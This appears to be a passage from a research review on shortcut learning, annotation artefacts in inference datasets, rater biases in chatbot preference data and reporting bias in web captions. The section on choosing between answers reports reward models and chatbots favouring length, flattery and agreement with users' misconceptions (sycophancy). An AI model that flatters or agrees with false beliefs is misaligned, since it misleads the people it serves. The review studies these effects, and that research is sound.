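Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified type of network with two cues of unequal strength. They also trained a standard network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures. This is good evidence of the problem, because the hair is visible and its color can be classified without using gender.

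Another of their experiments is less clear. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. The network's accuracy was 91.1% on the training pictures and 23.7% on the test ones. But the dataset's makers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digits' shapes could predict at most 75% of the training labels, while the colours matched 80% to 90% of them. The network was therefore justified in relying on colour in training, where it was the better cue.

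*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares training on skewed and clean data to locate the effect inside image networks. The skewed data mainly caused the early layers to pick up the shortcut cue and the deep layers to lose the core feature. The problem was spread through the whole network.

### Shortcuts when the object is a perfect guide

A network can also learn a cue that adds no information. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated data with 300 input numbers per item. One number always gave the correct class. Another, the cue, matched the class 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model, which adds weighted inputs, on 1,000 items. It classified all of these correctly but scored below 40% on new items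 in which the cue usually pointed to the wrong class.

Training with the usual loss tends towards the smallest weights that still classify every training item correctly by a fixed margin. A weight of 0.1 on the large cue has the same effect on the output as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature, so the model can use smaller weights by relying on the cue. It then fits the remaining 10% of the items using their random noise, which is different in new items.

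This seems to conflict with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models are almost unbiased. One likely reason is that their data had no noise dimensions, so a linear model could not memorise the exceptions. If so, a model needs a way to handle the pictures that the shortcut gets wrong before it can rely heavily on the shortcut. Large networks can memorise many pictures.

### Theories of when the shortcut gives way

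Two theories from 2026 address what happens as the network sees more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description consists of the model itself and the corrections that the model still needs. The total for a model p and N pictures is

$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

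where L(p) is the length of the model's description and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per picture caused by its imperfect predictions. The core feature wins over the shortcut when N exceeds

$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

In the tench example, the fish shape alone saves about 0.29 bits per picture compared with the hand alone. If the shape takes 3,000 more bits to describe, the shape becomes the better choice at about 10,000 pictures. But shape and hand together predict the labels better than shape alone, so training on more pictures from the same source doesn't favor dropping the hand.

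Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape. In another version, the pictures also contained watermarks that were highly predictive but came in many patterns. Networks first relied on shape and then, with more data, memorised the watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory compares models that each use a separate cue, whereas the real networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of cues in between.

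*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer. The correct class depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone helps predict it. A third input usually matches the class and serves as the shortcut. The paper proves that the network learns the shortcut first and that the shortcut's strength grows exponentially. If items where the shortcut doesn't match the class are rare enough, accuracy approaches 0% on them and 100% on the rest, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

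The proof holds only if the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut, in a separate group of units. This would fit the tench findings, where a classifier recognised most fish when no hands were visible but still counted fingers as evidence. Some retraining methods depend on this outcome, since they are designed for a network that has learned the object but gives it too little weight.

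Both theories attribute a network's early reliance on a shortcut to the shortcut's simplicity. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks merely rely on patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns are frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. The artificial experiments are evidence against frequency as the full explanation, because Shah and colleagues' networks relied on one simple number over 49 others that were more reliable. Frequency is harder to rule out as the explanation for web photographs, where people's habits determine both how often a cue appears and how uniform it looks.

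### Which cues are spurious?

Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that their answers depend on those surroundings much less than a network's do. Using context is therefore not an error in itself, and researchers need another reason to object to a contextual cue.

Bell and Wang classified the reasons given in 287 papers for calling a correlation spurious. Many papers gave more than one reason: 44% mentioned whether the correlation holds on new data, 36% its relevance to the task, 28% harm and 18% its resemblance to human judgement. Only 4% used the causal definition from statistics.

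A cue is spurious, by the causal criterion, if changing it would not change the right answer. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of a review that says "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" normally leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only "pizza" is spurious. Counting how often each word appears with each label cannot reveal this difference, because both words correlate with the label.

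A correlation meets the generalisation criterion if it holds in new settings, and the human-intention criterion if the developer wanted the model to use the cue. The three criteria often, but not always, agree.

| Cue and prediction | Does changing the cue change the right answer? | Does the correlation hold elsewhere? | Would a developer want the model to use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hand, for "tench" | No | Not where people hold up other things | No |
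| Bright moonlight, for the tide | No | Yes | Yes, if only the forecast matters |
| "Not", for a negative review | Yes | Not if writers use negation differently | Only together with the words it negates |

The moonlight example comes from Bell and Wang. The moon's phase affects both the tide and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, but shining a lamp on the sea would not move the water. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a tide forecast based on moonlight could work reasonably well as long as there is a moon. Moonlight might therefore help a sailor without a tide table, even though a researcher who wanted to explain tides would reject it as a cue.

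Removing "not" from "the pizza was not great" reverses the opinion, so the word is not spurious by the causal criterion. But a model that has learned that "not" usually signals a negative review may misjudge reviews by people who often write "not bad". Eisenstein also shows that in a perfectly balanced dataset, "not" could be uncorrelated with the label and still change the right answer in every sentence. He concludes that nobody can define spuriousness usefully without knowledge of the task.

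Human intention can also set more than one standard. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, while people go by its shape. Skin texture seems relevant to the task because it belongs to the animal, but people don't judge by it alone. What the developer intends also depends on the list of classes. Bell and Wang point out that ImageNet has a class for the tench but none for the angler. If the label were "person showing off a fish", the developer would also want the model to recognise the hands holding it.

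A correlation can also hold on new data and still do harm. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups predict abusive comments. A filter that uses this correlation will also remove harmless comments in which people mention their own identity.

The generalisation criterion is incomplete until somebody names the new settings, because no correlation holds in every setting, even for core features. In the tench example, the fish-shape detector rarely fires on the other pictures because few of them show fish. At a fish market it would fire on nearly everything, and the model would label carp and perch as tench. People don't intend the model to use the hand as a cue in either setting, but at the market even the animal's own shape, which is the right kind of cue, needs more detail to identify a tench.

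## Shortcuts of people paid to write and judge text

The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures could only accept or reject what a search had found. Workers have more influence over many text datasets, because they write the examples themselves or decide which of two responses a chatbot should learn from. An annotation artefact is a pattern that comes from how workers did the task and reveals the answer.

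### Three sentences for every caption

The best-studied artefacts come from natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). The hypothesis can follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset from 2015, workers read a photograph's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI (MNLI) followed in 2018 with premises from many kinds of writing.

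Someone who writes or judges text for hours will look for quick methods. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) illustrates three of them with the sentences written for one caption, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock".

| Label | What the worker wrote | Quick method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the details vaguer |
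| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

The same methods show up in word counts. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain "animal", "instrument" or "outdoors" where the premise mentions a dog, a guitar or a beach. Neutral ones add a reason or a detail such as "tall" or "first". Contradictions often contain "nobody" or "no". They also often contain "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many captions describe dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction".

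Length is also a cue. An annotator can easily write a hypothesis that must be true by removing words from the caption, or one that might be true by adding them. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while half of all hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral.

### Guessing the label without the premise

To measure how much these patterns reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, and gave it only the hypotheses. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the time on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label would score 34% to 35%. The labels describe how a hypothesis relates to its premise, which the classifier never saw, so nearly all of the difference must come from artefacts. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019),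 hypothesis-only models from Poliak and colleagues (2018) also did better than always giving the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

The classifier must be adding up many cues that are each rare or weak, because none of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions.

A classifier that receives only hypotheses has to rely on such cues, but a model that also receives the premise might not. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. Hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap could exaggerate the effect of the cues.

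*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested this more directly by replacing the premises with uninformative ones. A model that ignored the cues would then have done equally badly on the easy and hard hypotheses. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was still 23.3 points more accurate on the easy ones, and it did worse than guessing on the hard ones.

### When every word comes from the premise

Annotators who write a hypothesis by deleting words from the premise leave a different kind of cue, which is visible only when the two sentences are compared. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three versions of this shortcut and counts the MNLI training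 pairs for and against each. The counts in each row include those in the rows below.

| The model assumes entailment if the hypothesis is | Example where this fails | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
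| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The first shortcut is right for 89% of the training pairs it applies to. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could get those right with a second shortcut about negation and never learn to use word order.

To find out whether models had learned these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. All three shortcuts predict "entailment" for every pair, but this is correct for only half of them. Four models trained on MNLI did very well on that half. On the other half, where guessing would score 50%, they mostly scored below 10%. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, misjudged every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the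 lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Other research had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. The model's design also matters. SPINN, which receives the grammatical structure of each sentence, did better on two of the three shortcuts than two other models trained on the same pairs.

### Haste or the instructions?

Gururangan and colleagues attribute the artefacts to workers' wish to save time, but they also noticed that SNLI's instructions included example answers. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence. The first example replaces "dogs" with the vaguer "animals" and uses the word "outdoors", while the second adds a purpose. All three features later turned up as artefacts.

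In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues examined the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly of questions and answers. On average, 73% of the examples shown to workers shared one dominant wording, and so did about 60% of the items collected. In a dataset about how long events last, all the examples and 87.6% of the test questions began with "How long", though that is also the natural way to ask about a duration.

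They therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the students had seen examples and in 38% when they had not. For a second dataset, "What is the name" fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. The experiment is small, and its participants were not paid crowdworkers, but it shows that examples can cause a pattern. It also suggests that people would have used some of these patterns without seeing examples.

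The patterns affect models less than their frequency suggests. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model T5 (and, for one dataset, a model specialised in arithmetic) on all the data. The smaller models scored 56.4 on questions with the dominant wording and 52.4 on the rest, while the larger ones scored 54.8 and 53.4. Training only on questions with the dominant wording produced much wider gaps.

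In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) later gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which have no incentive to hurry, unlike paid workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting text, compared with 72% for the same type of classifier on SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a set with about 45,000 contradictions. Some of the words typical of Llama's neutral sentences, such as "catch", came from the example in the instructions.

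A classifier trained on hypotheses written by SNLI's workers scored 88% on hypotheses generated by GPT-4, so the two sets shared many patterns. GPT-4 may have learned these patterns from people's writing, perhaps even from SNLI itself. Still, the task of contradicting one sentence after another can evidently produce artefacts even when the writer isn't in a hurry.

### Recognising the worker

A dataset can also contain the personal habits of individual workers, because a few people often write most of it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studies this in MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Adding the writer's identification number to each item raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance.

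Models normally don't receive a number identifying the writer, so Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers from the text alone. It did well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. (F1 combines the share of a writer's items that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The scores for MNLI stayed below 0.5.

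Geva and colleagues then tested models on writers who had contributed nothing to the training set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of new writers than on random test items. To check whether some writers just ask harder questions, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of a productive writer's items into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's items rose by 10 to 20 points on both multiple-choice datasets, which would not happen if the questions were only harder. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because MNLI is much larger and has 380 writers.

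A writer is harder to identify from one item than a phone was in the shampoo-bottle experiment. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), Chen, Hong and colleagues tried to tell which of four annotators had chosen a label and written its explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their best classifier was right 56.5% of the time from a single item and 96.4% from the average of 50 items.

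Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets. A model then gains less on the test from learning the habits of the training set's writers, but it can still learn them, and the test can't reveal habits that all the writers share.

### Attempts to remove the artefacts

Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting the easy pairs can fail as a remedy. If a dataset builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a cue for those labels. Deletion also removes examples of real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues think it would be better to balance the patterns across the labels.

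Filtering can still weaken a cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule that predicts the label from only the number of words the two sentences share. The rule's F1 score was 57% before filtering, 54% on the normal version of the finished dataset and 40% on the hard version. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%.

Another method, called product of experts, leaves the data alone and changes the training. Developers first train a weak model on the cues, for example on hypotheses alone. They then multiply its probabilities by those of the main model during training:

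$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y)\; p_{\text{cue}}(y)$$

Suppose the weak model gives "Nobody is in a pool" a 90% probability of being a contradiction, while the main model still gives each of the three labels equal probability. The product of their predictions gives the right answer a probability of 90%. As explained earlier, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1 here instead of 0.67. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the cues don't solve. Developers discard the weak model after training.

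The results are mixed. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the method lowered agreement between the main model and a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%. It is hard to tell how much the main model still relies on the cues, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right.

HANS gives a clearer measure. *UNMASK* reports that BERT, after ordinary training on MNLI, was right on 9.5% of the pairs where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. Product-of-experts training raised accuracy on these pairs to about 40% with cues found by simpler searches and to 54% with cues found by UNMASK, while accuracy on MNLI fell by less than a point. But the 54% is an average of three runs that varied widely, and guessing would score 50%.

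McCoy and colleagues also made the failures less severe by adding pairs like those in HANS to the training set, but this requires someone to know the shortcut beforehand.

### Current models on the inference tests

Modern language models are trained on far more text than these datasets contain, and developers usually test them without training them on the task. *Lost in Inference* (2024), by Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, tested Llama and Mistral models with only a few examples in the prompt. The best reached 80% to 90% on some inference tests, but no more than 70% on the hardest part of ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to make earlier models answer incorrectly. The paper also examined 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MNLI and found that all involved some ambiguity. In one case, 31 of 100 people chose the same answer as the model, though it was marked wrong.

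A high score can't show whether a model still uses the artefacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, investigated this by removing all the nouns from the sentences, which makes many pairs unanswerable for people. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. A model that drops from 90% to 70% on a task with three labels keeps 65%. Seven language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI.

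Either the models had memorised MNLI or its artefacts remained even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new pairs to distinguish between these explanations, with premises mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the known cues. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels. The table shows results for five of the eight models tested.

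| Model | Accuracy on intact cue-free pairs | R without nouns: MNLI style / cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs: MNLI style / cue-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9% | 50 / 42 | not tested |

All eight models scored at least 93% on the intact cue-free pairs, so they no longer need the cues. But when the nouns were missing, all eight kept more of their advantage on pairs in MNLI's style. The pattern reversed when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, and so removed "not", "no" and "never". Memorisation can't explain this, since none of the models had seen the pairs.

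The cue-free hypotheses are longer, so they keep more nouns and verbs, which might explain part of the reversal. A comparison within the MNLI-style pairs partly avoids this problem. When nouns were removed, scores fell 11 to 28 points less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others.

Fine-tuning on MNLI can still produce the old failures. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained a LLaMA and a Qwen model on a small part of MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, the models scored 39.2% and 45.1%. Adding general principles of the task to the training raised the scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, about the level of guessing.

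### Choosing the better of two answers

Chatbot developers pay people for a different kind of judgement. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. Any feature of an answer that helps predict the raters' choices can raise its score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

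Raters cause a chatbot's habit if they choose answers that have it over otherwise equal answers, and training on those choices makes it more common. A habit can also come from earlier training or from the reward model's errors. Raters tolerate such a habit if their choices fail to remove it.

**Length.** In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer answer matched about 56% of the choices in WebGPT, where people had compared answers to questions, about 60% in a collection based on Stack Exchange votes, and 63% in one generated by a language model. Training chatbots with a reward based only on length produced most of the improvement that the real reward models had produced.

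A 56% preference for the longer answer corresponds to a difference in reward of only about 0.24, but a chatbot can gain that reward on almost any question by writing more. The preference is also only a correlation, since longer answers may contain more useful information. Singhal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to reward models that learn to favor length too readily, so training seems to have amplified a cue that came from the raters.

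**Formatting.** *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by the operators of Chatbot Arena, estimates how style affects votes on the site, where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots. In its statistical model, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so a study that ignores length will overestimate how much voters like the formatting. These results are also correlations, because the study didn't add lists to otherwise identical answers.

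*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) does make such changes, using pairs of answers in which one version had more of a single trait: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and language models used as judges chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's in about 40%. On average, the traits correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's.

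This is the best evidence here against blaming the raters directly, because the people in the study slightly disliked the traits that the reward model rewarded. An imbalance in older preference data could still have taught the model to reward them. Training on additional pairs that penalise the traits only reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed about 15,000 human choices between pairs of answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. A language model described the answers in each pair, and a statistical model estimated which properties predicted the choice. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors.

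They also wrote answers to users who held common misconceptions. A reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. People usually preferred a well-explained correction, but for the hardest misconceptions they chose the agreeable answer more than a third of the time. Raters therefore sometimes reward agreement, but they aren't the only source of it. The chatbot already agreed too readily before this stage of training, and only some forms of the behaviour increased during it.

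**Familiar wording.** *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters favour text that sounds typical. It writes the reward for an answer y to a request x as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where π_ref is the probability that a language model gives the answer before preference training. If α is positive, raters prefer answers that the model already finds likely. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. They got 0.57 with one language model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another.

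The usual training method limits how far a chatbot may move from its starting point, with a strength β. Its ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the original model tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the exponent 1 + α/β is 5, the trained model tells the first 88% of the time and the second 12%. The original model already favoured the first joke, and the raters' taste for the familiar widened the gap. However, the estimate of α may partly reflect a preference for clarity, because two equally correct answers may differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical.

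Chatbots use words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more than most writers do. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that Meta's Llama model used more after training on human raters' preferences. They then imitated the raters' task by asking participants to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants systematically preferred the versions that contained them.

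This experiment varied the words themselves, so it comes closer than the counts of length or formatting to showing that raters cause a trait. It doesn't show how much of the overuse raters cause, because its participants were not the raters who had judged Llama's answers. Juzek and Ward also point out that people who rate chatbots may have different tastes from people who use them.

### When annotators use language models

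Many annotators now use language models, sometimes without the researchers' knowledge. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write text, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The paper cites estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use such models to produce text. Researchers warn workers or disable copying and pasting, but neither measure reliably stops the practice, and no detector reliably identifies the resulting text. If workers paste in a model's sentences, an inference dataset could pick up the model's habits, such as GPT-4's tendency to write about swimming pools, as well as the workers' own.

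In other projects, researchers give annotators the model's suggestions on purpose. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers and describes a shift from writing labels to checking labels a machine has written.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt with any of 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted.

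| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions saved no time, though annotators who saw them also had to answer a question about how helpful they were. These annotators felt more confident and said they understood the task better. They passed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they had not stopped paying attention.

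The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text applied it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored the same answers against the assisted labels. A Llama model's score rose about as much when it was scored against labels made with its own suggestions.

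The unaided labels aren't necessarily better, since the themes are open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have noticed some that tired annotators missed. But the experiment shows that five people can agree because they all saw the same suggestion, which makes agreement among annotators hard to trust as a sign of quality. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make the more general point in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree because they follow ambiguous instructions in the same way.

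A model trained on assisted labels would partly learn the habits of the model that suggested them, and a test set labeled the same way would not reveal this. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing annotators the model's confidence, or several alternatives instead of one set of labels, but they have not tested whether this helps. Researchers could also have some annotators label part of the data without suggestions, as the control group did in this study, to measure how much the suggestions changed the other labels.

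## Captions, alt text and news written for particular readers

Paid annotators write for the researchers who hire them. Most of the text models learn from was written for other readers, such as a friend, a shopper or a newspaper subscriber. Writers leave out what their reader already knows or doesn't need, and put what the reader most wants first. A model trained on their text gets few examples of what they omit, and it may learn to pick out important facts only when they come first.

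### What people don't bother to say

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow four maxims without thinking about them. They say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds to believe (quality), keep to the subject (relevance), and speak clearly and briefly (manner). Because of the maxim of quantity, people seldom write down what everybody knows, which causes problems for machines that learn from text. The gap between how often something is true and how often people say it is called reporting bias.

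In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme measured this gap by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Phrase | Times found | Phrase | Times found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| "my eyes", "her eye" and so on | 18,455,030 | "my spleen", "her spleen" and so on | 47,216 |

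People also write more about what interests them. The United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and 101,474 motorcycle crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash, though these ratios are rough because the text covers more than one year and country. A program that treats such text as an accurate record can draw odd conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme retell a story about Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge. The only people it contained from before 1900 were famous, so it inferred that everyone born before then was famous.

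The distortion depends on how willing writers are to mention each possibility. If P(v) is how often something has the value v, and m(v) is the chance that a writer mentions v when it is true, then the share of mentions that give v is

$$\frac{P(v)\,m(v)}{\sum_u P(u)\,m(u)}$$

Reporting bias can mislead a model or leave it with too little to learn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of yellow bananas and 40% of green ones. Then 68% of the bananas with a stated colour are green, and a model could wrongly learn that most bananas are green. If writers mentioned both colours equally rarely, the proportions would be right, but the model would have few examples.

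*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found reporting bias in large text collections, where writers name a colour less often for objects that have one typical colour. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), language models only partly overcome this kind of bias, and models that also learn from pictures do better on visual facts. A photograph shows that a banana is yellow even if the caption doesn't mention it, but a model can't learn what a word means from pictures if their captions hardly ever contain that word.

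### Alt text for search engines and shoppers

The largest public collections of captioned pictures take their captions from alt text, which website owners attach to pictures so that screen readers can describe them to blind visitors. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down* (2024), investigated how a German non-profit used alt text to build LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion pictures that helped train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Its developers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with alt text. They used CLIP, the model that matches pictures to captions, to score how well each text fitted its picture, and kept the pairs that scored above a threshold.

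Fewer than 40% of pictures on the web have alt text, so sites whose owners or users have a reason to write it are over-represented. Pinterest supplied about 155 million pairs. It built the captions on its pages from alt text, so users learned to write it before posting a picture. The shop platform Shopify supplied 140 million, often worded to raise a shop's position in search results. SlidePlayer, which hosts presentations, supplied 72 million and seems to fill in alt text automatically with words from the slides.

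Buschek and Thorp conclude that alt text mostly reflects what a site's owner wants search engines to find. One caption, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", gives the product and the brand but not where the sunglasses are or how many pairs are pictured. The conclusion is plausible, but the three sites together supplied only about 6% of the collection, and Buschek and Thorp don't count how many of the remaining captions have a commercial purpose.

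The filter also favours captions identical to text printed in the picture, since these pairs tend to score highest. This may be one way that sellers' lettering gets into training data. Raising the filter's threshold by just 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, about 16% of the collection.

### Position, number, negation and time

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used Grice's maxims to predict four omissions in captions, then counted how often they occur.

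- **Position.** Someone with a picture of a cat and a dog will write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" gives more detail than most readers need, suggests that the cat matters more, and leaves it unclear whose left the writer means.
- **Number.** Six cats take longer to count than "a group of cats" takes to write, and few readers care about the exact number.
- **Negation.** Nobody writes that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots unless someone has asked about parrots.
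- **Time.** In a picture of a boy throwing a ball, it's too obvious to mention that the ball will fall afterwards, and a writer who wasn't there may not know what happened before.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues searched captions for keywords such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". Many matches were irrelevant ("jeans under $25" doesn't describe position), so they checked 100 matches of each kind in each collection and reduced the totals accordingly. The table gives their estimates of the share of texts that contain each kind of information.

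| Text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
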